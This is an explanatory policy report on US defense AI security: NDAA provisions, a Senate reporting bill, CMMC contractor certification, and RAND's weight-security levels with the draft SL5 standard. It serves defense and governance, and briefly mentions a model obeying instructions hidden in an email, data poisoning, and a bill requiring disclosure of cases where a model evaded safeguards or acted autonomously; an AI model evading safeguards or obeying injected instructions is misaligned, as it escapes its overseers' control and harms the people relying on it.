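This saves time, but the official has to judge a new model from whatever evidence the team has collected. The Department of Defense concedes in the guide that there is no single answer to what evidence is sufficient. For a closed commercial model, the vendor has much of the information about training, and the team may not get it unless the contract requires it. The guide already advises organizations to write cybersecurity standards into their contracts, and they could add a requirement for this information.

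About a third of the guide consists of tables that match controls to threats from ATLAS, MITRE's public collection of attacks on AI systems. To counter a compromised supplier, for example, the guide suggests checking the model's provenance, a control that NIST leaves out of its moderate baseline. For models in use, it suggests output filtering and "tainting", in which an organization plants marked data so that it can recognize a stolen copy. When an organization retires a system, it should destroy the weights and test results along with the data.

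Section 1512 lists several threats that the guide's threat tables don't specifically cover. The tables include model extraction and poisoning, but have only a general entry for "injection attacks" and none for jailbreaks or serialization attacks. A section 1512 policy would at least have to address these threats by name.

A Department of War instruction, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), made part of the guide binding when it took effect on September 8. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the instruction allows the department's organizations to use an AI tool for proprietary software development only if the tool was built to the guide's security requirements and has formal approval. The vendor must guarantee by contract that it will not share government data and prompts or use them to train outside models, and it must let the department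 audit the tool's use. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a security-critical or safety-critical function.

The chief information officer relied on the 2025 guide for this instruction more than two months after the section 1512 policy was due. This is weak evidence that no newer policy had replaced the guide by then.

### A frontier host and a logistics company

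The guide lists safeguards for a military organization to consider. A section 1513 contract rule would have to turn such a list into duties for particular companies. Tailoring matters at this step, as two hypothetical contractors illustrate. The first hosts a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) in its own data centers for hundreds of thousands of military users. The second takes a small open-weight model, fine-tunes it on ten years of truck repair records to predict which spare parts a depot will need, and delivers it for the department to run on its own servers.

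| | Frontier host | Logistics company |
|---|---|---|
| What it holds | Valuable weights and the users' prompts | Repair records and a modified public model |
| If someone steals it | A rival state gains a model it may be unable to build | The model adds little, but the records may show which units lack working trucks |
| If someone tampers with it | Many users and agents rely on a corrupted model | A depot orders the wrong parts |
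| Suitable requirements | Staff vetting, guarded buildings, strict limits on copying weights, constant monitoring | Access limits on the records, checks for poisoned data, proof of the base model's origin, a fingerprint of the delivered file |

Under the proportionality clause, the host belongs in or near the strictest tier and the logistics company well below it. Anyone can already download the logistics company's base model, so keeping its weights in a guarded data center would be expensive and protect almost nothing. Imposing the same rules on both would either drive small companies out of the market or leave the frontier model too exposed.

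The tailoring rule also distinguishes companies by the work they do. The logistics company chose the training data, so it should check the data for poisoning. The frontier host may have received a finished model from another company and have no way to inspect its training data. The host's duties should focus on access, storage and monitoring, and the developer should be responsible for how it trained the model. If the developer has no agreement with the department, however, the contract rules would have to apply to it through the host.

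A model's size is only a rough guide to the risk. If the department asked the logistics company to add deployment schedules to the repair records, the small model might reveal where units were going and when. An enemy might want that information more than it would want a general chatbot. The company's requirements should then become stricter, even though its model is no more capable than before. A rule based only on capability would not account for the added risk, but the proportionality clause is broad enough to cover it.

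### Assessing the models themselves

Sections 1512 and 1513 mostly concern protecting AI systems. In section 1533, Congress also asked for a common way to judge which models the department should use. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Secretary must form a cross-department team to develop a framework for assessing AI that the department builds or buys. The framework must include standards for performance, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the department's ethical principles for AI.

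The law firm WilmerHale's *What The NDAA Means For AI And Cybersecurity* (2025) gives deadlines of June 2026 for the team and June 2027 for the assessment framework. The section 1513 framework has no deadline, so the assessment framework could be finished first.

Sections 1513 and 1533 overlap on security requirements. Section 1513 could sensibly cover how a company guards a model, and section 1533 how the model behaves under attack. A company hosting a frontier model could have excellent security and still offer a model that obeys instructions hidden in an email. A common test would also help the officials who apply the tailoring guide, since they must currently decide for themselves how much evidence about a model is enough.

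Congress is also pressing the department to approve systems faster. Section 1521 requires deadlines for the officials who authorize cloud services. An official who faces a deadline and has no agreed security test for models may rely on the vendor's evidence.

### The proposed reporting duty for large AI contractors

A Senate bill, S. 5601, would require large AI contractors to tell the department about their security without waiting for the section 1513 framework. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced the bill, called the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on September 29, 2026, and it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

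According to The Vanguard USA (2026), a company must meet two tests before the bill covers it. It must have, or be seeking, AI contracts with the department worth at least $100 million in total. It must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over the previous three years, counting affiliated companies, or use a model from a company that did:

covered = contracts ≥ $100 million and (own research ≥ $1 billion or model from such a developer)

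The logistics company, with a contract of perhaps $5 million, would be exempt no matter whose open-weight model it started from. A software company with $150 million in contracts for tools built on a frontier model would be covered, even if it did little AI research and never held the weights. It might have to ask the model's developer for much of the information it must report.

Covered companies would describe how they vet staff, control access, secure their supply chains and prevent theft of model weights. They would also report known or suspected espionage, theft and sabotage. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, adds that companies would have to disclose who has access to the weights, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted autonomously without a prompt. Section 1513 does not explicitly require companies to disclose such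 cases.

The bill sets several time limits:

| Duty | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Secretary issues the reporting rules | 180 days after the bill becomes law |
| Company submits its security information | With any bid for a contract |
| Company certifies that the information is still accurate | At least every 90 days |
| Company reports an acute national security risk, such as stolen weights | 72 hours after discovery |
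| Company reports a material vulnerability or worrying model behavior | 7 days after finding that it is material |
| Secretary tells the armed services committees of an acute risk | 7 days after the company's notice |

GSA's clause also has a 72-hour deadline for reporting security incidents, but it applies when an incident may affect government data. Under S. 5601, a company would have to report stolen weights even if the thief took no government data.

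Banks told Vincent that the bill would give the department "the visibility it needs to stop insider threats". The bill would do less to raise security directly. Its reporting rules would require a company to describe its safeguards, and its guidance on reducing insider threats would be voluntary. A company with weak safeguards could comply by describing them accurately, although the department might then decide not to buy from it. The department would also depend heavily on what companies chose to tell it, and companies could come to treat the certification required every 90 days as a formality.

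In June, Jackson (2026) made a milder proposal in the House. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* called for the Secretary to publish voluntary guidance on insider threats and stated that no contractor would have to follow it. The amendment had no dollar thresholds, so the guidance would have been addressed to logistics companies as well as companies that host frontier AI.

### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

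Congress could add stronger or clearer AI security rules in the next annual defense act, but had not agreed on a final text by mid-November 2026. The House passed its version on July 22 by 219 votes to 206. That version would create a program to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The program could supply some of the threat reports the department needs to decide which systems belong in section 1513's strictest tier.

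The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a subcommittee text from May, also includes a framework for quickly securing, authorizing and deploying AI models on the department's shared platforms. The proposed framework is section 1512 of that text, and section 1513 concerns autonomous weapons. Neither would be a new version of the 2026 act's section with the same number.

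The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a different bill in June. MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms* reports that the bill would create a department-wide system for deploying AI agents and require all the military services to apply the Risk Management Framework uniformly. Consistent rules would make it easier for one service to rely on another's assessment of a model. A vote to begin debate in the full Senate failed on July 14, and debate had not started by late July.

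The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain because Democrats will take control of both chambers in January and the parties disagree about defense spending and Iran. According to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, Senator Tim Kaine, a Democrat on the Senate committee, said in mid-November that he expected the defense act and the spending bill to "get resolved at the same time". Any bill, including S. 5601, that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

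## CMMC: how defense contractors' security is checked

The Department of Defense already checks its contractors' security through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), and in section 1513 Congress told the department to build on that program for AI. CMMC covers companies that keep sensitive but unclassified government information on their own computers. For most of them, it only checks the safeguards their contracts already require. The department relies on about 200,000 companies, roughly three-quarters of them small, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), so it cannot inspect them all itself.

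### Three levels and three kinds of check

A company's level depends on the information it handles. Federal contract information is non-public material that a company receives or produces under a government contract. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is more sensitive and includes, for example, technical drawings and specifications. The original design was as follows:

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who checks |
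|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The company or, if the CUI is defense-related, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | The same 110 plus 24 more | A Department of Defense assessment center, every three years |

In a self-assessment, the company examines its own systems and enters the result in a department database. A third-party assessor reads the company's policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests selected safeguards, as the think tank CSIS explains in *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies.

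The department's program manager chooses the level for each contract, and a bidder must have reached it by the award. The program's phases are separate from the levels and set its timetable. Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025, with self-assessments. Phase 2 would have introduced third-party assessments a year later. Phase 3 would then have added Level 3, and Phase 4 would have covered all remaining contracts by November 2028.

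### The 110 requirements and the 72-hour clause

The Level 2 requirements come from NIST's SP 800-171, a publication on protecting CUI in systems the government does not own. They include rules on logins, staff training, encryption and monitoring. The department still uses Revision 2, although NIST has published Revision 3.

A contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, has bound contractors with CUI to these requirements since 2017, long before CMMC. It also requires a company to report a cyber incident to the department within 72 hours of discovery if the incident affects the protected information, the system that holds it, or the company's ability to provide support the department has designated operationally critical.

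If a contractor stores the information with an outside cloud provider, that provider's security must be equivalent to FedRAMP's moderate baseline. This affects companies that only use AI as well as those that sell it. An engineer who pastes a controlled drawing into a public chatbot has sent it to an outside provider, and the company has probably broken the clause if the service doesn't meet the standard.

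Civilian agencies may get similar rules, though these are still only proposed. Holland & Knight reports that in June 2026 the government updated the proposed regulation, which would apply requirements derived from SP 800-171 to CUI under all federal contracts.

### A scoring example

Under the department's scoring method, a company starts with 110 points and loses 1, 3 or 5 for each requirement it does not meet, depending on how much the gap matters. A company that met none of them would score −203.

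The logistics company from the previous section fine-tunes a small model on truck repair records. Suppose the department has marked those records as CUI and the company lacks three safeguards. It has no multi-factor login (5 points). Every engineer can open every repair record, so it fails the least-privilege requirement (3 points). Its screens do not lock when someone walks away (1 point).

110 − 5 − 3 − 1 = 101

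A company with gaps can receive conditional status if it scores at least 88 (80% of the maximum). It then has 180 days to close the gaps. The logistics company scores well above 88 but still does not qualify, because the department generally lets companies postpone only one-point requirements. The main exception is for encryption that works but lacks the required government validation. Companies also cannot postpone a few one-point requirements, such as escorting visitors.

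If the company adds multi-factor login and restricts access to the records, its score rises to 109. It can then receive conditional status and fix the screen locks within the 180 days. Level 1 has no grace period, so a company must meet all 15 requirements at once.

The minimum score is fairly new. Contractors could previously post any score, however low, according to *A CMMC Pause Deep‑Dive Review with Brett Cox*, a podcast from Summit 7, which sells compliance services.

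### How many contractors met the standard

For about eight years the government mostly took contractors' word that they complied, and the few outside checks found problems. In 2019 the department's inspector general reported that contractors did not consistently protect CUI as required, a finding that led to the creation of CMMC. In 2022 the inspector general reviewed 10 research contractors and found all of them in violation, according to CSIS.

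*Rulemaking by Memo* (McLaughlin and Rishikof, 2026) mentions industry assessments in which no company was fully compliant. These results are bad, but they don't show how widespread or serious the failures are. Ten research contractors cannot represent 200,000 companies, and a company that lacks just one of the 110 safeguards is in violation. Nobody seems to have published scores for a random sample of contractors, which would be the best evidence of how far self-assessments overstate compliance.

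### What the department suspended

The Department of War suspended Phase 2 on July 13, 2026, four months before it was due. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) attributed the suspension to "prohibitive compliance costs and bureaucratic burdens" that it said were driving innovative companies out of defense work. It also announced a task force to review the whole program within 60 days.

Program managers may now ask only for Level 1 and Level 2 self-assessments, as National Law Review explains. Contracting officers must remove third-party assessment and Level 3 requirements from open solicitations and, at the next convenient modification, from existing contracts. Until a contract is modified, the contractor must keep meeting the terms it signed.

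The 110 requirements, the 72-hour clause, the yearly affirmations and the posting of scores all stayed in force. The department also said it would carry out "select government-led assessments", so the government could still check a company that assesses itself.

The July memos were instructions from officials. On September 3 the department issued a class deviation that added the suspension to its purchasing rules, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026). McLaughlin and Rishikof doubt that the July memos were lawful. The department had adopted CMMC through two formal rules after public comment, and they argue that it needed the same process to remove requirements from signed contracts, though they accept that the department could slow the timetable. Class deviations do not normally go through public comment, so this one may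 not fully answer their objection.

Prime contractors can still demand certification from their suppliers. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a summer 2026 survey by the assessment company Redspin, in which only 23.3% of prime contractors said they were relaxing Phase 2 requirements for subcontractors. About 78% of all respondents were still working toward certification or already had it. Redspin sells assessments and probably reached companies that take them seriously, so the true share may be lower.

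### Does certification shut out small companies?

The published cost estimates differ widely, mainly because they measure different things. CSIS and Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* report the department's own estimates, which cover only the assessment. The Small Business Administration (SBA) also counted the cost of the safeguards. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports one company's actual price quote, from a House hearing on November 18.

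| Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|
| About $102,000 | Department's estimate of a small company's first third-party assessment, including about $31,000 for the assessor |
| $104,670 to $117,768 | The department's range for third-party assessments in its 2024 rule |
| About $388,600 | SBA's total for a small company that may assess itself |
| About $593,800 | SBA's total for a small company that needs a third-party assessment |
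| Just under $200,000 | Quote to a five-person company for preparation, assessment and repairs |

By the SBA's figures, the outside assessment adds about $205,000, or roughly a third of the total. The rest pays for safeguards that contracts have required for years, so McLaughlin and Rishikof conclude that the suspension saves companies much less than officials suggested. They are right about what the contracts required, but a company that had skipped the safeguards would have had to pay the full amount once an assessor was due, and would naturally count all of it as the cost of CMMC.

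Compliance is still a burden for small companies. A company seeking its first defense contract has to pay for compliance before it earns anything from the department, while established competitors often have compliant networks already. For a five-person AI company, $200,000 could easily be more than the profit on its first contract. CSIS also reports that prime contractors increasingly require Level 2 of suppliers that do not handle CUI, in case the primes need to share CUI with them later.

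The department also argued that there were too few assessors. Its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that more than 100,000 companies needed assessments and only about 100 assessors could provide them (DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*). Her figure of 100 seems to count organizations rather than people, since CSIS reports 92 approved organizations with 633 certified assessors in late 2025.

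McLaughlin and Rishikof answer that assessors had spare capacity. Using monthly figures from the program's accreditation body for November 2025 to June 2026, they estimate that assessors working at only half their available capacity could have issued about 2,939 Level 2 certifications. Assessors actually issued 1,666, already more than three times the roughly 500 that the department had projected for the first year.

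Both sides have a point, because they are looking at different periods. Assessors were not short of time in June 2026, when they issued 279 certifications in a month. But the department's rule estimated that about 76,000 companies would eventually need a third-party assessment, and a certification lasts three years. Keeping them all certified would take:

76,000 ÷ 36 months ≈ 2,100 assessments a month

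That is about five times the capacity McLaughlin and Rishikof calculate, which is slightly more than 400 a month, and well over twice what their method would give if every assessor were fully booked. Phase 2 could probably have started on time, but the later phases needed many more assessors. GAO had warned in March that the department had no documented plan for this risk, and that frequent waivers could undermine the program.

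Relying on self-assessment is risky because companies have a strong reason to give themselves a good score, and Chinese and Russian intelligence services target the information these companies hold. A theft from a small supplier can do as much damage as one from a large company. The department would do better to help small companies pay for outside assessments than to stop requiring them. According to Pillsbury, the draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027 contained a $50 million grant program for this. At the department's own figure of $102,000 per assessment, that would cover about 490 assessments.

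### What the task force has found

The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and Davies said more than half favored the suspension (Harper, 2026, in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). She criticized CMMC for checking security at one point in time and said the department wanted more continuous checks, like those FedRAMP does with automated evidence.

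*CMMC Pause*, by the security company Hive Systems, recounts Federal News Network's reporting on internal summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from defense companies. Many respondents complained about software licenses, specialized systems, paperwork and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some named assessment fees, but much of the expense came from the underlying requirements, which the suspension left in place.

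In October the task force outlined several options. In the short term, the department could give assessors more consistent guidance, mark CUI more clearly and explain which systems need protection. Later it could accept work done under other security frameworks, change the deadlines for fixing gaps, move to Revision 3 of SP 800-171, or restart Phase 2 in a narrower form. The suspension was still in place at the November hearing.

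Clearer marking looks like the most useful of these. At the hearing, Lyndon Lattie, whose company SmartCert had received the $200,000 quote, said the task force had found that clearer marking could do the most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. If only three drawings in a package of 200 are sensitive but the whole package carries the CUI label, every supplier that receives it has to secure the whole package. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a machining company, warned that prime contractors cannot always cut the sensitive details out of a drawing, because a supplier often needs the full drawing to make the part.

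### Lost contracts and false claims

A company without the required status cannot win the contract. If a company with conditional status misses the 180-day deadline, that status expires. The company then becomes ineligible for further awards at that level, and the department can use its ordinary contract remedies, such as withholding payment or terminating the contract.

Much larger sums are at stake under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's losses plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an executive who signs the yearly affirmation without checking it takes a serious risk. Whistleblowers can bring the case themselves and keep a share of the money.

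On November 3, 2026, the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with the aerospace companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that outside consultants had told ILC in 2018 and 2024 that it lacked dozens of required safeguards. The government calculated that ILC would have scored −59 out of 110 in 2018 and 21 in 2024, and said that ILC's faulty assessments had made it ineligible for some contracts. ILC also allegedly kept defense information with a cloud provider without making sure the provider met the FedRAMP standard. The government did not allege a breach, and ILC did not admit liability. ILC's former director of cybersecurity, who filed the suit, will receive $2.35 million.

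Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* reports that MORSE Corp paid $4.6 million in an earlier case. Holland & Knight describes a $4.6 million settlement over inflated scores and argues that the suspension increases this kind of risk. A company that assesses itself has no outside assessor's report to show that it acted in good faith.

These penalties give executives a reason to be honest, but they are a poor substitute for inspections. The ILC case covered conduct from January 2018 to October 2024 and was settled two years later. It also depended on an insider who knew the systems and was willing to sue, and a five-person company may not have one.

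### What CMMC leaves out for AI

CMMC protects government information that contractors hold. The definition of CUI that GAO quotes excludes information in a company's own systems that neither came from the government nor was created for it. If a developer trains a model on its own data at its own expense, the weights are normally not CUI, even if the military later depends on the model. The developer could reach Level 2 without the assessor examining the servers where the weights are stored.

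The program can still protect weights by accident if they are on the same network as CUI, because the multi-factor login, monitoring and access limits then cover both. But companies often build a small separate environment for CUI to keep costs down, which leaves the training servers outside the assessment. Stealing the weights from those servers might not trigger the 72-hour clause, because no defense information would be affected.

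Fine-tuned models are harder to classify. If the repair records are CUI, the logistics company should treat the weights it trained on them as CUI too. Ideally, the contract would settle this, since the company and its assessor may otherwise disagree.

The 110 requirements also have little to do with how a model behaves. None requires a contractor to look for poisoned training data or test for prompt injection. The logistics company could score 110 and still deliver a model that recommends the wrong parts because someone planted false repair records before the company received them. Davies similarly complained that CMMC was all about data and did nothing to make a factory's production line more resilient.

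None of the task force options that Hive Systems describes would close these gaps, and Revision 3 of SP 800-171 is also about protecting CUI. Section 1513 also covers technology that contains no government information, so the department would have to widen what CMMC protects before building its AI framework on the program.

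## Protecting model weights: the RAND levels and the draft SL5 standard

CMMC does little to protect model weights. The most detailed guidance on protecting them is voluntary and comes from outside government. The research organization RAND published a scale of five security levels in 2024, and a nonprofit task force released a draft standard for the top level, SL5, in March 2026.

### Why weights need their own protection

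A developer cannot recall or switch off stolen copies of its model weights, whereas an agency can lock an intruder out of its email by changing the passwords. The thief can run the model on other servers and pass on more copies. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out that the thief can also leave out the safeguards that the developer applies to its commercial product.

A rival that steals a model's weights avoids nearly all the expense of making the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). To run a stolen model, a thief who has the weights needs only suitable chips and the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), and the weights may reveal the architecture.

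Weights are also easier to guard than a company's other secrets. They can fill a terabyte (a trillion bytes) or more, and few employees need to read the whole file. By contrast, an engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and a short conversation can reveal some research ideas, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

Rivals can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers. This doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights, so securing the servers that hold them doesn't prevent it. CISA, the NSA and the FBI warned that six Chinese companies had distilled US models through millions of requests, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies recommended stronger identity checks on accounts and closer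 monitoring for unusual use, such as requests that continue around the clock.

### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It then defined each level by the attacker that a system at that level should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker | Examples of added safeguards | Government standard RAND refers to |
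|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption, multi-factor login | CISA's model for network access, lowest stage |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops, outside security reviews | NIST's framework for secure software development |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use weights but makes copying them hard | SP 800-171, and CMMC Level 3 once final |
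| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data | FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, armed guards | Protection equal to that for top secret intelligence |

Each level includes all the safeguards of the levels below it. The last column shows how far ordinary federal standards go. SP 800-171 contains the 110 requirements of CMMC Level 2, but RAND treats them as only one part of SL3. A contractor with a perfect CMMC score could therefore be well short of SL3.

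RAND also asks for independent layers of defense, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 needs two, SL4 four and SL5 eight. The number rises because state hackers often know of unreported software flaws, so defenders must assume that some layers will fail.

In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. In its press release for the report, RAND (2024) listed several simpler measures as priorities, including reducing the number of people with access and setting up programs against insider threats. It said that none was widely in use, although companies could introduce all of them within a year.

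The experts mostly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but not on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 safeguards would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. SL4 and SL5 are therefore informed judgments, and RAND presents its lists as guidelines, not a compliance standard.

### Where leading developers stand

In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. ProtoThema attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

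Neither article cites a published assessment, so outsiders cannot check the ratings. But Anthropic has said much the same about itself, acknowledging in its August risk report that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers using advanced techniques. It added that no leading developer had reached the required level. OpenAI told the newspaper that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection.

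This affects agencies even if they use the models only through approved cloud services. Impact level 5 protects the copy of the weights that serves the military, but a spy would look for the least protected copy, which may well be on the developer's research servers.

Supporters of light regulation argue that companies already have enough incentive to guard their most valuable property. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the RAND report's first author, argues that they don't, because a company bears only a fraction of the harm from a theft or a planted backdoor. A company that spends heavily on security also falls behind competitors that don't.

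Similarly, Anthropic now argues that some safety commitments make sense only if its competitors match them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organization. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic names SL4 in its industry-wide recommendations. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to".

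### The SL5 draft

The SL5 Task Force is a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote its draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), with advice from AI companies, data center operators and government specialists. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former NSA cybersecurity director, among others, but note that being listed does not imply endorsement.

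The draft SL5 standard is meant to protect model weights against an operation equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The task force intends it mainly for a company that has nearly automated its own AI research. Such a company may earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, and other states would have strong reasons to steal that model.

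The task force wrote the draft as an overlay on SP 800-53, the format NIST is using for its own AI overlays. Each entry reprints a NIST control and fills in its blanks or adds guidance. But NIST did not issue this overlay, and no agency or company has to follow it.

Version 0.1 of the SL5 standard covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The full standard will start from the Defense Department's Impact Level 6, so a company that followed only the draft would lack many basic safeguards. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. Each company chooses which of its models need this protection, and the draft calls these "covered models".

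### An isolated network and weight enclaves

NIST's standard control on network boundaries lets a system connect to outside networks through guarded gateways. The task force would prohibit all outside connections. The SL5 network may span several sites, but traffic between them must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data.

This network contains weight enclaves, which hold the covered models and only the systems that need direct access to their weights. Those systems are used to train, fine-tune and run the models, and to study how they work internally. Each enclave must be in a single building, and no network cable may connect two enclaves directly. Most researchers would work outside the enclaves, sending requests in and receiving answers.

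Ordinary federal controls already include lists of approved software. In an enclave, the company must also test and cryptographically sign every program, and the AI chips must run only signed code. Nobody may write and run code interactively there, so a researcher who wanted to examine a model's internals would have to write the program elsewhere, wait for it to be tested and signed, and collect the results through a deliberately slow connection. Experiments written by AI models run outside the enclaves, on confined machines with few privileges.

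Signatures alone aren't enough, because an attacker might combine several approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. The task force calls this a composition attack and expects companies to check sequences of operations as well as individual ones.

### How long a theft would take

NIST's exfiltration control requires an organization to prevent the unauthorized removal of data and to test whether it can. For weight enclaves, Thiergart and colleagues add hardware that physically cannot send data out faster than a set rate. This limit works even if an attacker gets past every other defense unnoticed.

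The time needed to steal a model is its size divided by the rate. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits. At 1 megabit (1 million bits) per second:

8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds ≈ 93 days

The draft gives no figure for the limit and lists the right threshold as an open question. RAND did suggest figures in 2024. For SL4, its example was a yearly total of 5% of the size of the weights. For SL5, it allowed no more than 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network. The results depend heavily on the size of the file:

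| What the thief takes | At 1 megabit per second | At 50 gigabytes a month | At 5% of the original size a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1-terabyte model compressed to a quarter | 23 days | 5 months | 5 years |
| A 1-terabyte model | 93 days | 20 months | 20 years |
| A 5-terabyte model | 463 days | 8 years and 4 months | 20 years |

A thief could compress a model by rounding its numbers, for example from 16 bits to 4. The rounded model may be somewhat worse but still useful. A company should therefore base its limit on the smallest version worth stealing, which may be much smaller than the file on its servers.

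A limit of 1 megabit per second would probably be too loose for a 1-terabyte model. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, so a spy could copy the whole file several times. At 50 gigabytes a month, copying it once would take 20 months. By then the developer would probably have a better model, though the stolen one could still be dangerous.

The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. For plain text, the optimists seem right. A 300-word answer is about 1,800 bytes, so 50 gigabytes a month is enough for roughly 28 million answers. Agents that produce long chains of reasoning, large programs or video would use up the allowance much faster. The task force suggests removing the model's reasoning before an answer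 leaves the enclave, or sending out only combined results.

The method works only if the weights are much larger than the useful output. It would not protect a one-page research idea or a small but valuable model. The task force says a company needs other controls for such a model.

### Encryption inside the chips

Companies routinely encrypt data in storage and on networks, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to compute with them. While the weights are decrypted, an attacker who controls the server may be able to read them. Confidential computing prevents this by keeping the decrypted weights in an isolated part of the processor that even the server's administrator cannot read.

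The task force would require AI accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run large models, to block the server's access to their memory before they decrypt anything. They would also have to encrypt data sent to other accelerators, store their keys in protected hardware, and prove that they are running approved firmware before they receive any weights. Because an attacker might open the chips, they would need protection against tampering and might have to erase their data if someone tried to tamper with them.

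Thiergart and colleagues found that accelerators on sale in March 2026 fell short of this. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depended on the server's main processor, so an attacker who broke that processor's protection could undermine both. Manufacturers also excluded physical attacks from the threats their products were meant to resist, and current designs did not prevent composition attacks.

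The task force describes two possible solutions. One is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that keeps the main processor out of the trusted part of the system and checks the order of operations. The other is for a developer to allow only larger, prepackaged operations that it has verified in advance. The second approach would not require the chipmaker's help, but it would make the developer's software more complicated. New security features take years to design, so companies have to ask for them long before they buy the chips.

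RAND's own proposal for SL5 went further, describing a sealed device that would store the weights, run the model and allow limited fine-tuning, but could never output the weights. Unlike an isolated network, such a device could serve outside customers. RAND knew of no working example in 2024. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) later asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank areas of AI security by importance. Confidential computing came fourth and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth. These rankings do not indicate how soon either technology will be ready.

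### People, buildings and suppliers

NIST's dual authorization control requires two people to approve an action, but lets each organization choose which actions need it. The task force would apply it above all to operations on covered models and the keys that protect them. At least one of the two people would have to belong to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The company should enforce the rule technically, for example by giving each person only part of a key, so that one bribed employee could not copy the weights.

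Federal agencies already assign a risk level to each job and screen the people who fill it. The task force sets out five sensitivity levels for a company's staff. Everyone fills in a private version of the SF-86, the questionnaire for US security clearances, and people at the top two levels also have interviews. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the third level and above must report foreign contacts, and those at the top accept restrictions on what they do after they leave.

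The buildings follow government specifications for rooms that hold the most sensitive intelligence. The secure areas generally have no windows, and people enter through two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind an employee. At least two authorized people must be present at all times. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are prohibited. Shielding blocks the faint radio signals that computers give off, which a well-equipped spy can use to reconstruct data. The draft is stricter than the usual government rule on cables that carry enclave traffic out of the secure area. It requires hardened, alarmed conduits even when the traffic is encrypted, while the usual rule covers only unencrypted traffic.

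For supply chains, the task force mostly adopts NIST's existing guidance, SP 800-161. Companies would inspect critical hardware, for example with X-rays, and look into their suppliers' own suppliers. They would also test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to check that the security features work as promised.

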